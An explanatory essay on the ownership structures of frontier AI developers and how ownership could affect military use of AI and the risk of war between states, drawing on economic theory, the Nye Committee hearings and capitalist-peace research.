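# Who owns frontier AI, and how ownership affects its military use

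## What does it mean to own frontier AI, and what counts as military use?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build and own these models, and their customers include armed forces. The US military, for example, used Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok in its 2026 war with Iran. Governments have begun to take shares in technology companies, and some people want them to build frontier AI themselves, alone or with other states. Supporters and opponents of these proposals both assume that it matters who owns frontier AI.

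Ownership of frontier AI could affect both its military use, meaning any use by or for armed forces or intelligence agencies, and the chance that states go to war. People often confuse these outcomes, but an army can use far more AI without making war more likely, and a war scare can start over an AI project in which no army is involved.

### Who owns the developers now

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had raised in June. SpaceX has merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, so its listing is relevant here too. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are divisions of large listed firms, so anyone who buys Alphabet or Meta shares is buying into an advertising business as well as a frontier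 developer.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still privately held and raises money from invited investors. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for a stock market listing in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* lists the Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the investors in the November 2026 funding.

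No government owns any of these companies, but state money is already invested in them. An Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund co-founded MGX. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) describes the stake as a significant minority holding, which Humain expected to convert into SpaceX shares.

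Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are profit-making companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's purpose, as stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a company sells shares to the public, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. That wording does not rule out military customers, and both companies have sold to the Pentagon. The duty is also hard to enforce from outside, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit costs the company money (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026).

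### Four rights that can come apart

Ownership of an AI company includes the rights to share in its profits, to vote, to hold and run the model itself, and to decide whatever law and contracts leave open. Different people can hold each of these rights.

Anthropic shows how far a company can separate voting power from a claim on profits. Amazon owns 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, but both hold non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Another share, also without a claim on profits, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. However,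 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

The people with the votes still have reason to care about profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million ordinary shares for each founder, including some stock options. At the first day's closing price of $97, each holding was worth over $20 billion on paper. A large military contract would make the founders richer through these shares, regardless of what the special share pays.

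The third right concerns the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, retrain it and strip out its refusals. A deal turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that corporation. Microsoft does not control it but kept intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Chambers, *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership*). When a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, an army can run the model without asking the owner.

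Economists have built a theory of ownership on the right to decide what contracts leave open. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the fact that no contract can list every situation that may arise. On their account, the owner of an asset has the right to decide in situations the contract does not cover, which they called the residual right of control. Hart and John Moore developed the idea in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They argued that because an owner can shut other people out of the asset, those who depend on it have a weaker bargaining position and less reason to invest in the relationship.

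This fits military AI fairly well, because a contract signed in 2025 cannot specify how an army may use abilities that a model acquires in 2027. Under private ownership, the company decides, unless it has given up that right by contract. When the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic allow "all lawful purposes", it was in effect asking for this residual right without buying the company.

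In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny examined when the state should own an asset itself, with prisons as their main example. A private prison company keeps what it saves, so it has reason to cut spending even in ways that make the prison worse but don't breach the contract, such as training guards poorly. A public manager keeps little of any saving, and so has weak reasons to cut corners or to improve anything. State ownership therefore does better where hidden cuts do great harm and new ideas matter little, and private ownership does better in the opposite case. Frontier AI fits neither case, because skimped safety testing could do enormous harm and the business depends on new ideas. The theory therefore identifies the tradeoff between state and private ownership of frontier AI but doesn't settle which is better.

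Suppliers and governments can also have control over an AI company without owning it. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, a weakness it disclosed to investors (summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). The US government exerted control in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended all access to two of its strongest models after US authorities raised national security concerns. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted its restrictions.

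### From private company to treaty organisation

Some forms of ownership fall between a wholly private company and a government laboratory. For example, a state can buy ordinary shares in a company. In August 2025, the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which gave it a claim on profits but very little say in how the company is run.

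A golden share, by contrast, gives a government a veto over certain named decisions, regardless of its claim on profits. The US government obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, and can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let a government block sales to foreign armies. It would be a poor way to make an unwilling company serve its own country's army, because a veto cannot compel action.

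When a state agency holds an asset, the government owns it outright but may have someone else run it. The US Department of Energy, for example, owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and pays a contractor to operate it. Multilateral ownership means that several governments own something jointly, through a treaty organisation or a shared company. People who want an international AI project often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as an example.

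Each form divides the four rights differently, so we can't tell much about which rights a government has just from knowing that it "owns part of" an AI company. A state with a tenth of the profits and no votes may have less influence over military use than a ministry that is only a big customer.

### The ladder of military use

"Military use" of AI ranges from formatting a memo to running a weapon that selects its own targets. These uses can be ranked by how close they bring the software to the use of force.

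1. Office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial models to do research, format documents and analyse video. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed.
2. Intelligence analysis. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it until protests by its employees led the company to announce in 2018 that it would not renew the contract.
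3. Targeting support. A government version of Grok ran inside the Maven Smart System, a descendant of that project, during the 2026 war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a court filing that the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.
4. Cyber attack. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations around the world. A few of the attempts succeeded, as NDTV Profit notes.
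5. Autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from decades before ChatGPT, circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar that it detects.

The order is rough. A cyber attack on a hospital can kill more people than an autonomous weapon that shoots down missiles. Military uses at some levels can also arise without any decision by the owner of a frontier model, since the Harpy was developed without frontier AI and hackers misused Claude Code against its owner's wishes. A programme can also move to a higher level, as Maven did. It began by labelling video and nine years later was helping to process about 20 targets an hour.

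### Why more military use need not mean more war

Explaining how the ladder connects to war requires an account of why wars happen. The standard starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks why two sides ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, and they could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting would produce.

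In a simple example, two states, A and B, disagree over a province worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war destroys 0.1 of value for each side. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A should accept any deal that gives it more than 0.5, and B should accept any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, so both do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of that range, 0.2, equals the total value the war would destroy.

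Suppose A now gets better AI and climbs the whole ladder of military use, its chance of victory rises to 0.7, and B knows this. The range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8. A will demand more of the province and probably get it. B will hate this, but there is still no reason to fight. In the model, this large increase in military use does not raise the risk of war.

Other changes are riskier. If drones and software reduce each side's cost of war to 0.02, the range in the original example shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. A deal is still possible, but a small misjudgement can now make the two sides miss it.

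One of Fearon's explanations for war is misjudgement. Suppose that A, which has secret cyber weapons, puts its chance of winning at 0.85, while B still puts A's chance at 0.6. With the original costs, A holds out for at least 0.75 and B will give up no more than 0.7, so no deal satisfies both. In general, no deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined costs of war. A could try to close the gap by telling B what it has, but every state has reason to exaggerate its strength, so B may not believe it. B could also patch against any cyber weapon that A reveals. By the same logic, AI can make war less likely if better intelligence analysis gives both sides a truer picture of each other's forces. Their estimates then move closer together, and a rise to the second rung lowers the risk.

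A deal can also fail when both sides have all the facts. This happens when one side expects to grow stronger and cannot be trusted to keep today's bargain once it has; Fearon called this a commitment problem. A rival might fear an AI laboratory for this reason even if the laboratory has never sold anything to an army. And the arithmetic treats each state as a single person who pays the full cost of war. Leaders who do not bear the costs, or who profit from the fighting, may turn down a deal that would suit their country. (Fearon also discussed stakes that the parties cannot divide, but gave them less weight, since states can usually offer something else in compensation.)

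### Where the owner comes in

Ownership of the weapons or the software can matter only indirectly, by changing one of the quantities in this arithmetic or how far up the ladder an army gets.

Ownership most obviously affects military use by determining who profits from it. SpaceX launches military satellites for the US government and now also owns Grok, so its shareholders profit from Pentagon spending on both launches and AI. An owner whose customers are mostly foreign businesses has more to lose from a war. A government that owns an AI company also collects its profits, though it probably cares more about the AI's capabilities.

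Ownership also determines who can refuse a military use. A private company that has kept its residual right can turn down a use that its government wants, though the government may penalize it for refusing. A state agency usually takes orders from the same government that commands the army. Joint owners might each hold a veto. Refusal directly affects the ladder, but it could raise or lower the risk of war, since the company may be withholding a weapon or better information about the enemy.

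Ownership can also affect how rivals react. A foreign government has to guess what an AI project is for, and who owns it is one of the few things it can see from outside. It may find a listed company less threatening than a national programme, because the company publishes accounts and sells to anyone. Or it may reason that Washington could take over any American laboratory within days of a crisis, in which case private ownership would offer no reassurance.

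## Do owners who profit from war make war more likely?

The argument that private owners of arms companies lead countries into war has three premises:

1. Some owners make money from war, or from the fear of it.
2. Those owners can influence their government.
3. Their influence changes what the government decides about war.

A company can profit from war, or have political influence, without making war more likely. An arms maker may profit from a war it did nothing to bring about, and a company with political connections may use them only to win contracts. The effect of lobbying also depends on which decision it changes. A lobbyist who persuades a navy to buy another cruiser raises military spending, but the effect on the risk of war depends on how neighbouring countries respond.

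### From Hobson to Eisenhower

The English economist J. A. Hobson made the classic version of this argument in *Imperialism* (1902). He thought that rich people in Britain saved more than they could profitably invest at home, because most workers were too poor to buy what new factories would make. Investors therefore sent their money abroad and wanted the army and navy to protect it. Hobson thought that empire left the nation worse off, but continued because financiers, shipbuilders and arms makers gained from it and had influence over newspapers and politicians. His remedy was to spread income more evenly at home.

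Lenin borrowed a good deal from Hobson in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, which he wrote in 1916, but he rejected the remedy. He argued that the capitalist powers had already divided the world among themselves, and that because they grew at different speeds, the faster ones would sooner or later fight for a larger share. On this view, the wishes of individual owners hardly matter, and replacing a greedy arms maker with a scrupulous one would change nothing. (The part about uneven growth resembles Fearon's commitment problem, which can arise whoever owns a country's industry.)

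In the United States, the argument narrowed to the arms makers. H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen published *Merchants of Death* in 1934, and the title became a slogan. By the mid-1930s, according to an article of the same name in The American Conservative, organisations as different as the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the American Federation of Labor and the Hearst newspapers accepted the thesis to some degree. Smedley Butler, a Marine general who had fought on three continents, called himself "a gangster for capitalism". Despite their title, Engelbrecht and Hanighen thought that the war system had created the arms industry, not the other way round.

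President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, changed the argument again in his farewell address of January 1961. He warned of the "unwarranted influence" of the "military-industrial complex", meaning the armed forces and the permanent arms industry that had grown up around them. He thought the country needed both, and he accused nobody of starting wars. He feared that their combined influence would distort public spending and endanger democratic government. His claim was mainly about how much a country arms itself, and the armed forces, half of the complex he described, were already publicly owned.

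### What the Nye Committee found

The most thorough attempt to check the thesis came from the US Senate. A special committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, held 93 hearings between September 1934 and February 1936 and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*. The committee concentrated on wars in South America and the rearming of Germany, according to the historian David Shorten's *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924*. People remember it, however, for asking whether arms makers and bankers had drawn the United States into the First World War.

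The Nye Committee (1936), whose evidence included the companies' own letters, some of them incriminating, concluded that almost all the American munitions companies it investigated had at times used what amounted to bribery to win foreign orders. It found no record of any company helping a proposal to limit armaments, and many cases in which companies worked against one.

Companies also profited from selling to rivals. After Chile bought a fleet from the British firm Vickers, the American firm Electric Boat sold submarines to Peru. Electric Boat's president had admitted that the weapons Peru could afford would not ensure victory and would tend to bring the conflict to a crisis. In China, Boeing's agent reported that selling ten planes to the government in Canton was "quite a stimulant" to sales to the rival government in Nanking.

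Other evidence concerned American shipbuilders' attempts to influence naval policy. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about the threat of war with Japan. The newspaper that first ran the story had already discredited the story's source. American shipbuilders also paid an agent at the Geneva naval conference of 1927, where an agreement would have cut deeply into $53.7 million of cruiser orders. The agent later claimed credit for the conference's failure, but he had good reason to exaggerate, and the British and American governments already had serious disagreements about cruisers.

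The committee had strong evidence that arms makers profited from tension and tried to influence governments, but much less evidence that they had caused a war. It conceded in its report that the evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of" munitions makers. That is a small concession, since hardly any war has a single cause, but the committee also did not establish how much the companies had contributed to any particular war. On American entry into the First World War, the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says the committee found ample evidence of profit and little support for a conspiracy.

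The findings also implicate public bodies. The Army made its own rifles and field artillery, and the Navy built half of its battleships. Even so, the War Department encouraged private companies to sell modern weapons abroad so that they would still be in business when the next war came. It considered this more important than keeping the designs secret. Nye tried and failed to nationalise the arms industry, and the Senate cut off his funding after he attacked the late President Woodrow Wilson. His hearings did inspire three neutrality acts meant to keep the country out of foreign wars.

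The idea still has supporters. Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) called for a new inquiry after President Donald Trump requested $445 billion more for defence.

### When a leader gains more than the country

Nye's opponents could fairly ask why a government would fight a war that was bad for its own country just because a few people gained from it. Jackson and Morelli gave one answer in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They looked at the leader who makes the decision, instead of assuming that a state acts like a single person.

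Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the country's gains from a war divided by the leader's share of its losses. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would. A leader with a bias of 3 might receive 3% of any gains but bear only 1% of any losses.

In their model, war costs a country a fraction C of its wealth whatever the outcome, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. If p is the chance of winning and B the leader's bias, the leader wants to fight when

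B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth).

In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, each country gains 20 and loses 30, so war is a bad idea for both. A biased leader multiplies the expected gain by his bias, so he wants to fight once his bias exceeds 1.5.

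The other country can still pay the biased leader not to fight. An unbiased leader expects a net loss of 10 from a war and will pay up to 10 to avoid it. An opponent with a bias of 3 will accept 10, so there is no war. An opponent with a bias of 4 would want 12.5, which is more than the other side will pay, so they fight. They also fight if both leaders have a bias of 3, because neither will then pay the other enough. Both countries would have been better off with peace and no payment.

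Jackson and Morelli proved that two unbiased leaders who can make payments and binding promises never go to war in this model. They mentioned a leader's ties to companies as one possible source of bias, along with personal power and the hope of re-election. Bias can also fall below 1, for instance when a leader fears losing office after a defeat. Voters may deliberately choose a biased leader, because a leader who seems eager to fight can extract payments from other countries. A leader's eagerness for war is therefore weak evidence that business ties caused it.

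The model shows that private gain can cause a war that both countries would want to avoid. It doesn't estimate how large anyone's bias is in practice, and it doesn't treat arms makers separately. In the model, the cost of war is lost to everyone, but in reality part of it becomes revenue for arms makers, even those whose country loses. Arms makers also earn money when two countries arm for decades and never fight, so their owners have a clearer interest in military spending than in war.

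### What share prices can prove

Economists can more easily test whether companies gain from conflict, because share prices reflect what investors expect. In an event study, they take a sudden piece of news and measure how far a company's share price moved beyond what the general market would explain. They call this difference the abnormal return.

Jonas Savimbi, who led the rebel side, UNITA, in Angola's civil war, died in an ambush on 22 February 2002, and the two sides signed a ceasefire six weeks later. *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not* (Guidolin and La Ferrara, 2007) reports that diamond companies with concessions in Angola had an abnormal return of about −4 percentage points on the day of Savimbi's death, although they had been working in the middle of the fighting and might have been expected to welcome peace. Similar companies with no concessions there showed no such effect. Duarte,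 in a summary for Harvard's Kennedy School, adds that the cumulative fall reached 7% over the next three days, and that companies with more of their assets in Angola lost more.

Guidolin and La Ferrara suggested that war helped the companies by keeping out new competitors and making unofficial deals easier. It also weakened the government's bargaining position, they suggested, because both it and UNITA needed cash quickly and had to compete for the companies' business. The article, as quoted in EconoSpeak's *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not* (2008), includes a former miner's claim that foreign dealers paid UNITA just $250 for prospecting rights. The quoted passages also show that the industry was not purely private, since foreign companies had to form partnerships with Endiama, the state diamond company, and army generals made money by supplying the mines with security guards.

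That sample included only seven companies, none of which made weapons. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009) studied 153 arms makers and 18 events that suddenly increased or reduced fighting in eight countries under United Nations arms embargoes. When fighting gets worse, a company that secretly breaks the embargo should gain, while one that obeys it shouldn't, and may lose because legal sales will take longer to resume.

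They found both reactions. When conflict worsened, arms makers had three-day abnormal returns of −0.4 percentage points if they were based in countries with little corruption, and above +1 percentage point if they were based in highly corrupt countries. The pattern appeared in at least 13 of the 18 events, and the two groups did not differ this way when the countries in conflict were not under embargo. DellaVigna and La Ferrara inferred that some companies in corrupt countries were selling illegally, directly or through intermediaries, and estimated the yearly profit at $1 million to $3 million for the median company.

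These results support the premise that some owners gain from war, but private arms makers in different countries had opposite interests in the same wars. The most likely reason is that their governments had different laws and enforced them to different degrees. A government may therefore be able to change what an owner wants without taking over the company.

But share prices reflect only what investors expect a company to earn, not whether its managers wanted a war, lobbied for one or got their way. The Angolan diamond shares would have fallen just as far if the managers had spent years urging both sides to stop fighting. Investors can also be wrong. DellaVigna and La Ferrara acknowledged that they could not test their assumption that investors knew about illegal sales.

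The method is of little use so far for studying frontier AI. OpenAI has no public share price, and Alphabet's shares mostly reflect the prospects of Google's advertising and cloud businesses.

### How much AI companies earn from armies

Revenue is more direct evidence. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, but it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start. OpenAI's agreement was to run for about a year and Anthropic's for two.

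If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on each contract, OpenAI would have received about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, or 2% of the $5 billion annual rate its sales had reached by August 2025. Alphabet would have received less than 0.1% of its 2024 revenue of $350 billion. The contract would have been a much larger share of revenue for xAI, which reportedly expected only about $500 million in 2025. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, where the AI contract matters less than military launches and satellites.

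These figures omit some military income. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and armed forces can use a developer's models through other suppliers. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's total sales have grown several times over since 2025, and military income would have had to grow as fast to keep its small share.

Specialist defence companies, by contrast, get much of their revenue from governments. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software including the Maven Smart System, earned about 55% of its $2.9 billion revenue in 2024 from military and civilian government customers. Anduril, which builds drones and other weapons, had revenue of about $1 billion that year, nearly all of it from defence. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that bad times are good for his company.

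Neither Palantir nor Anduril is a frontier developer. Palantir runs other companies' models inside its own software. The owners with the most to gain from military use therefore often don't own the models, and a government purchase of OpenAI would not change Palantir's or Anduril's interests.

A developer may value a military contract for more than the revenue, because the same government decides on chip exports, antitrust cases and permits for data centres. A company might accept a small Pentagon contract to keep officials friendly. That gives it a reason to agree to military use but little reason to want a war, and a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could ruin it.

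AI companies have access to the government. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US elections and then led a cost-cutting drive for the new administration. In June 2025 the US Army appointed the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and OpenAI's chief product officer as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, to advise it on technology. In 1936 the Nye Committee complained about similar access through the Army Ordnance Association, which let munitions companies' staff take part in War Department politics.

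Evidence that this access changes decisions about war is much weaker. The public record mostly shows AI companies seeking contracts and favourable rules. Advisers who sell AI may well persuade an army to buy more of it, or to use it for targeting sooner. That would increase military use of AI, which could raise or lower the risk of war for the reasons in Fearon's model.

### Who gains from talk of a race with China

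AI companies might also profit from fear of a rival country, even if they earn nothing from war. Officials who believe the United States is in a race with China may be more willing to give developers electricity, money and freedom from regulation.

Some AI companies have described AI as a contest between nations when lobbying the US government. In March 2025, in its proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI warned about the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for relief from state AI laws. It also asked to remain free to train on copyrighted material, arguing that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not. Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, had used stronger language that January in a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

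This resembles the shipyard that circulated a war scare while a naval bill was pending, but a company can also gain from a true warning. The shipyard's story came from a discredited source, while DeepSeek really had just released a model that came close to the best American ones, at what it said was a much lower cost.

Lobbying records don't show how much the companies rely on the argument. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums are small by Washington standards; Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. US law requires lobbyists to disclose the topics they raised but not what they said about them, so the filings can't show whether a meeting about AI policy focused on China or on copyright.

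The companies also want different things from the rivalry with China. Anthropic has argued for stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of its competitors. Nvidia, a very rich company that sells the chips, has used its influence to push for more trade, arguing that America will win by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump largely sided with Nvidia and agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

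The main objection to this argument is that the United States and China would have reasons to compete even without the AI companies and their lobbyists. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit with no products. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. The dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949.

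This reply is right about where the rivalry came from, but the companies could still make it worse. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can be dangerous in itself, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. Chinese officials hear this talk too. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for export controls on the grounds that they could help give the United States and its allies a commanding and long-lasting lead. A Chinese official who believed him would have a reason to act before they gained that lead, which is how a commitment problem can end in preventive war.

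Private ownership is harder to blame, because public bodies also gain from fear. In the late 1950s the US Air Force produced some of the highest estimates of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, while asking for more missiles and bombers of its own. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The Air Force had no shareholders, but its budget depended on the Soviet threat much as the shipyards' orders had depended on the Japanese one.

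## Does commerce give owners a reason to keep the peace?

Most businesses lose money when their country goes to war. They lose foreign customers, ships stay in port and governments raise taxes to pay for the fighting. Political scientists use the term "capitalist peace" for the thesis that private markets and investment therefore make war between states less likely.

Supporters of the thesis disagree about how it works. Some think war destroys the wealth a conqueror hopes to take, others think owners use their influence to prevent war, and others think financial markets help rivals judge each other's threats. Patrick McDonald, a political scientist at the University of Texas, tested the version that matters most here, which is about whether the state or private people own a country's property.

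### Angell on why conquest doesn't pay

The English journalist Norman Angell made the best-known case that commerce gives countries a reason to keep the peace in *The Great Illusion* (1910). A medieval king could carry off his neighbour's gold and cattle, but by 1910, Angell thought, a rich country's wealth consisted largely of credit and contracts, which lose their value when an army invades. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, the panic would spread to German banks that depended on London, and Germany would lose far more than it had taken. Annexing land would not enrich the conqueror either, because the inhabitants would keep their houses and businesses.

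Angell told a critic before the First World War that he considered war extremely likely, although people often say he thought it had become impossible and that 1914 proved him wrong. The "illusion" of his title was the belief that conquest paid, and he expected statesmen to go on fighting for as long as they held it. He didn't want Britain to cut its military budget in the meantime.

In Fearon's model, the loss of trade that Angell described adds to the cost of war. In the earlier example, state A overrated its chance of winning a province and held out for 0.75 of it, while B would give up no more than 0.7. If the collapse of trade costs each side another 0.1, A will settle for 0.65 and B will give up as much as 0.8, so the same misjudgement no longer prevents a deal. But a state with more to lose is also easier to threaten, and B may hand over more of the province than it would have before.

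In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) used a formal model of economic conflict to examine what each of two states could gain by transferring wealth from the other's economy, and what the transfer would cost. He concluded that states with sensitive, highly integrated economies of similar size have little to fight over if their governments represent their people.

Neither argument depends much on who owns the wealth. A state-owned bank would be as hard to loot as a private one.

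### Owners who wanted peace

In *The Sociology of Imperialisms* (1919), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that aggressive wars were left over from older societies, in which a warrior aristocracy needed fighting to justify its position. He thought that capitalism gave ambitious people something else to do, and that under free trade no class as a whole gained from conquest. However, he made an exception for industries protected by tariffs, because cartels that charged high prices at home and dumped their surplus abroad could profit from a larger protected territory. His argument therefore depends on open competition as well as private ownership. Frontier AI is some way from open competition, since it has only a few giant developers and governments limit chip sales.

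Jonathan Kirshner, in *Appeasing Bankers* (2007), argued that financiers are especially cautious about war because it brings inflation, public debt and unstable currencies. His cases include the United States before its war with Spain in 1898 and Japan between the world wars. In both cases, financiers were more reluctant to fight than many of their countrymen, but they lost the argument. Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, a former central banker, resisted higher military spending until rebel army officers killed him in 1936.

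Caution can also be dangerous. In Kirshner's French case, financiers disliked the cost of confronting Germany in the 1930s, which made it harder for France to resist Hitler. An owner who wants peace may help bring about a worse war later if the rival sees restraint as weakness.

Jackson and Morelli's model can include owners who lose heavily from war, because they may bring a leader's bias below 1, but only if the leader listens to them.

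### How investors could reveal a bluff

Rivals often can't tell whether each other's threats are serious. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that investors could help reveal which ones are.

Suppose a president threatens a neighbouring country. If the president's country has open financial markets, investors may sell its shares and currency and move their money elsewhere. A leader who is bluffing would rather avoid this damage, so one who keeps up the threat despite it is probably serious. The neighbour can then offer better terms before fighting starts.

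Gartzke tested the argument with data on governments' restrictions on foreign exchange and capital. He found that countries with open financial markets had fewer military disputes with one another, and that once he accounted for this openness, democracy no longer seemed to explain peace. He also attributed peace to economic development, which makes conquered land less valuable, and to similar foreign policy interests.

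The signalling argument needs private owners, or at least owners who are free to sell. Investors can't sell shares in a company that the government owns entirely. But a country has many other assets whose prices can fall, so nationalising one AI company would remove very little of the signal.

### McDonald's test of public property

McDonald (2007), in *The Purse Strings of Peace*, examined how owning substantial property affects a government. A government that relies on taxes has to keep taxpayers reasonably cooperative, because they can hide income, move money abroad or demand a say in policy, and many will use that say to oppose an expensive war. A government that owns oil wells or railways can spend the income from them without taxpayers' agreement. It can use that money to reward its supporters, stay in power despite an unpopular policy and buy weapons.

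This reasoning draws on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' decisions by whose support they need to stay in office and how they get it. The argument doesn't require anyone in a state oil company to want a war. The Nye Committee was concerned with owners who had a motive to encourage conflict, whereas McDonald was concerned with whether anyone could refuse to pay for a war.

McDonald used government accounts to measure public property. His variable, PUBLIC, was roughly the share of a government's revenue that came from sources other than taxes, so it measures financial independence more than ownership. A state railway that loses money, for example, gives its government no financial independence.

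McDonald's *The Invisible Hand of Peace* (2009) added a second hypothesis, that free trade also reduces conflict. McDonald tested pairs of countries between 1970 and 2001, and separately compared how many new military disputes countries entered each year at different levels of public property. The 2007 article found that governments with more public property were more likely to take part in military conflict. These studies count threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so more conflict in the data could mean more naval standoffs but no more wars.

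In *Capitalism, Commitment, and Peace* (2010), McDonald also found that states with a lot of public property were more likely to be targets of military conflict. He explained this as a commitment problem, in which a government that can rearm without asking taxpayers has trouble persuading its neighbours that it will stay weak.

Russia before the First World War shows how this could happen. In 1913 the state's vodka monopoly and its railways each brought in about a quarter of its ordinary revenue, before running costs. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war with Japan, and because it could use this money, it had less need for new taxes. The German government had more trouble raising money because it had to negotiate new taxes with parliament and the German states. Some German generals argued for fighting Russia before it grew stronger.

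On this account, Russia's public property made war more likely by frightening Germany, even though Russia itself had reason to wait. That is different from saying that public owners are more aggressive. (Vodka drinkers might also have wondered how the monopoly differed from a tax. They paid either way, but the government did not have to raise a tax rate to get more money from them.)

Norway's example suggests that public income need not lead to aggression. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and its oil fund pays for around a fifth of government spending, but parliament controls how much of the fund the government may use. One case can't refute a statistical tendency, but it does suggest that the power to withhold public money may matter more than ownership of the property that earned it.

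### Do the statistics hold up?

In *Capitalism and Peace*, Mousseau, Orsun and colleagues (2013) ran a version of McDonald's test, partly with data he had given them. They studied international crises instead of military disputes, and scored each pair of countries by whichever had the larger public sector. Larger public sectors were associated with slightly more crises, but the estimate was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.007. If there were no relationship, an estimate at least that far from zero would still occur about a quarter of the time.

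This result fails to confirm McDonald's finding but does not refute it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.022, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with one nearly three times as large as the estimate. Crises also differ from military disputes, because a government can face a crisis over sanctions or a new alliance without anyone threatening force.

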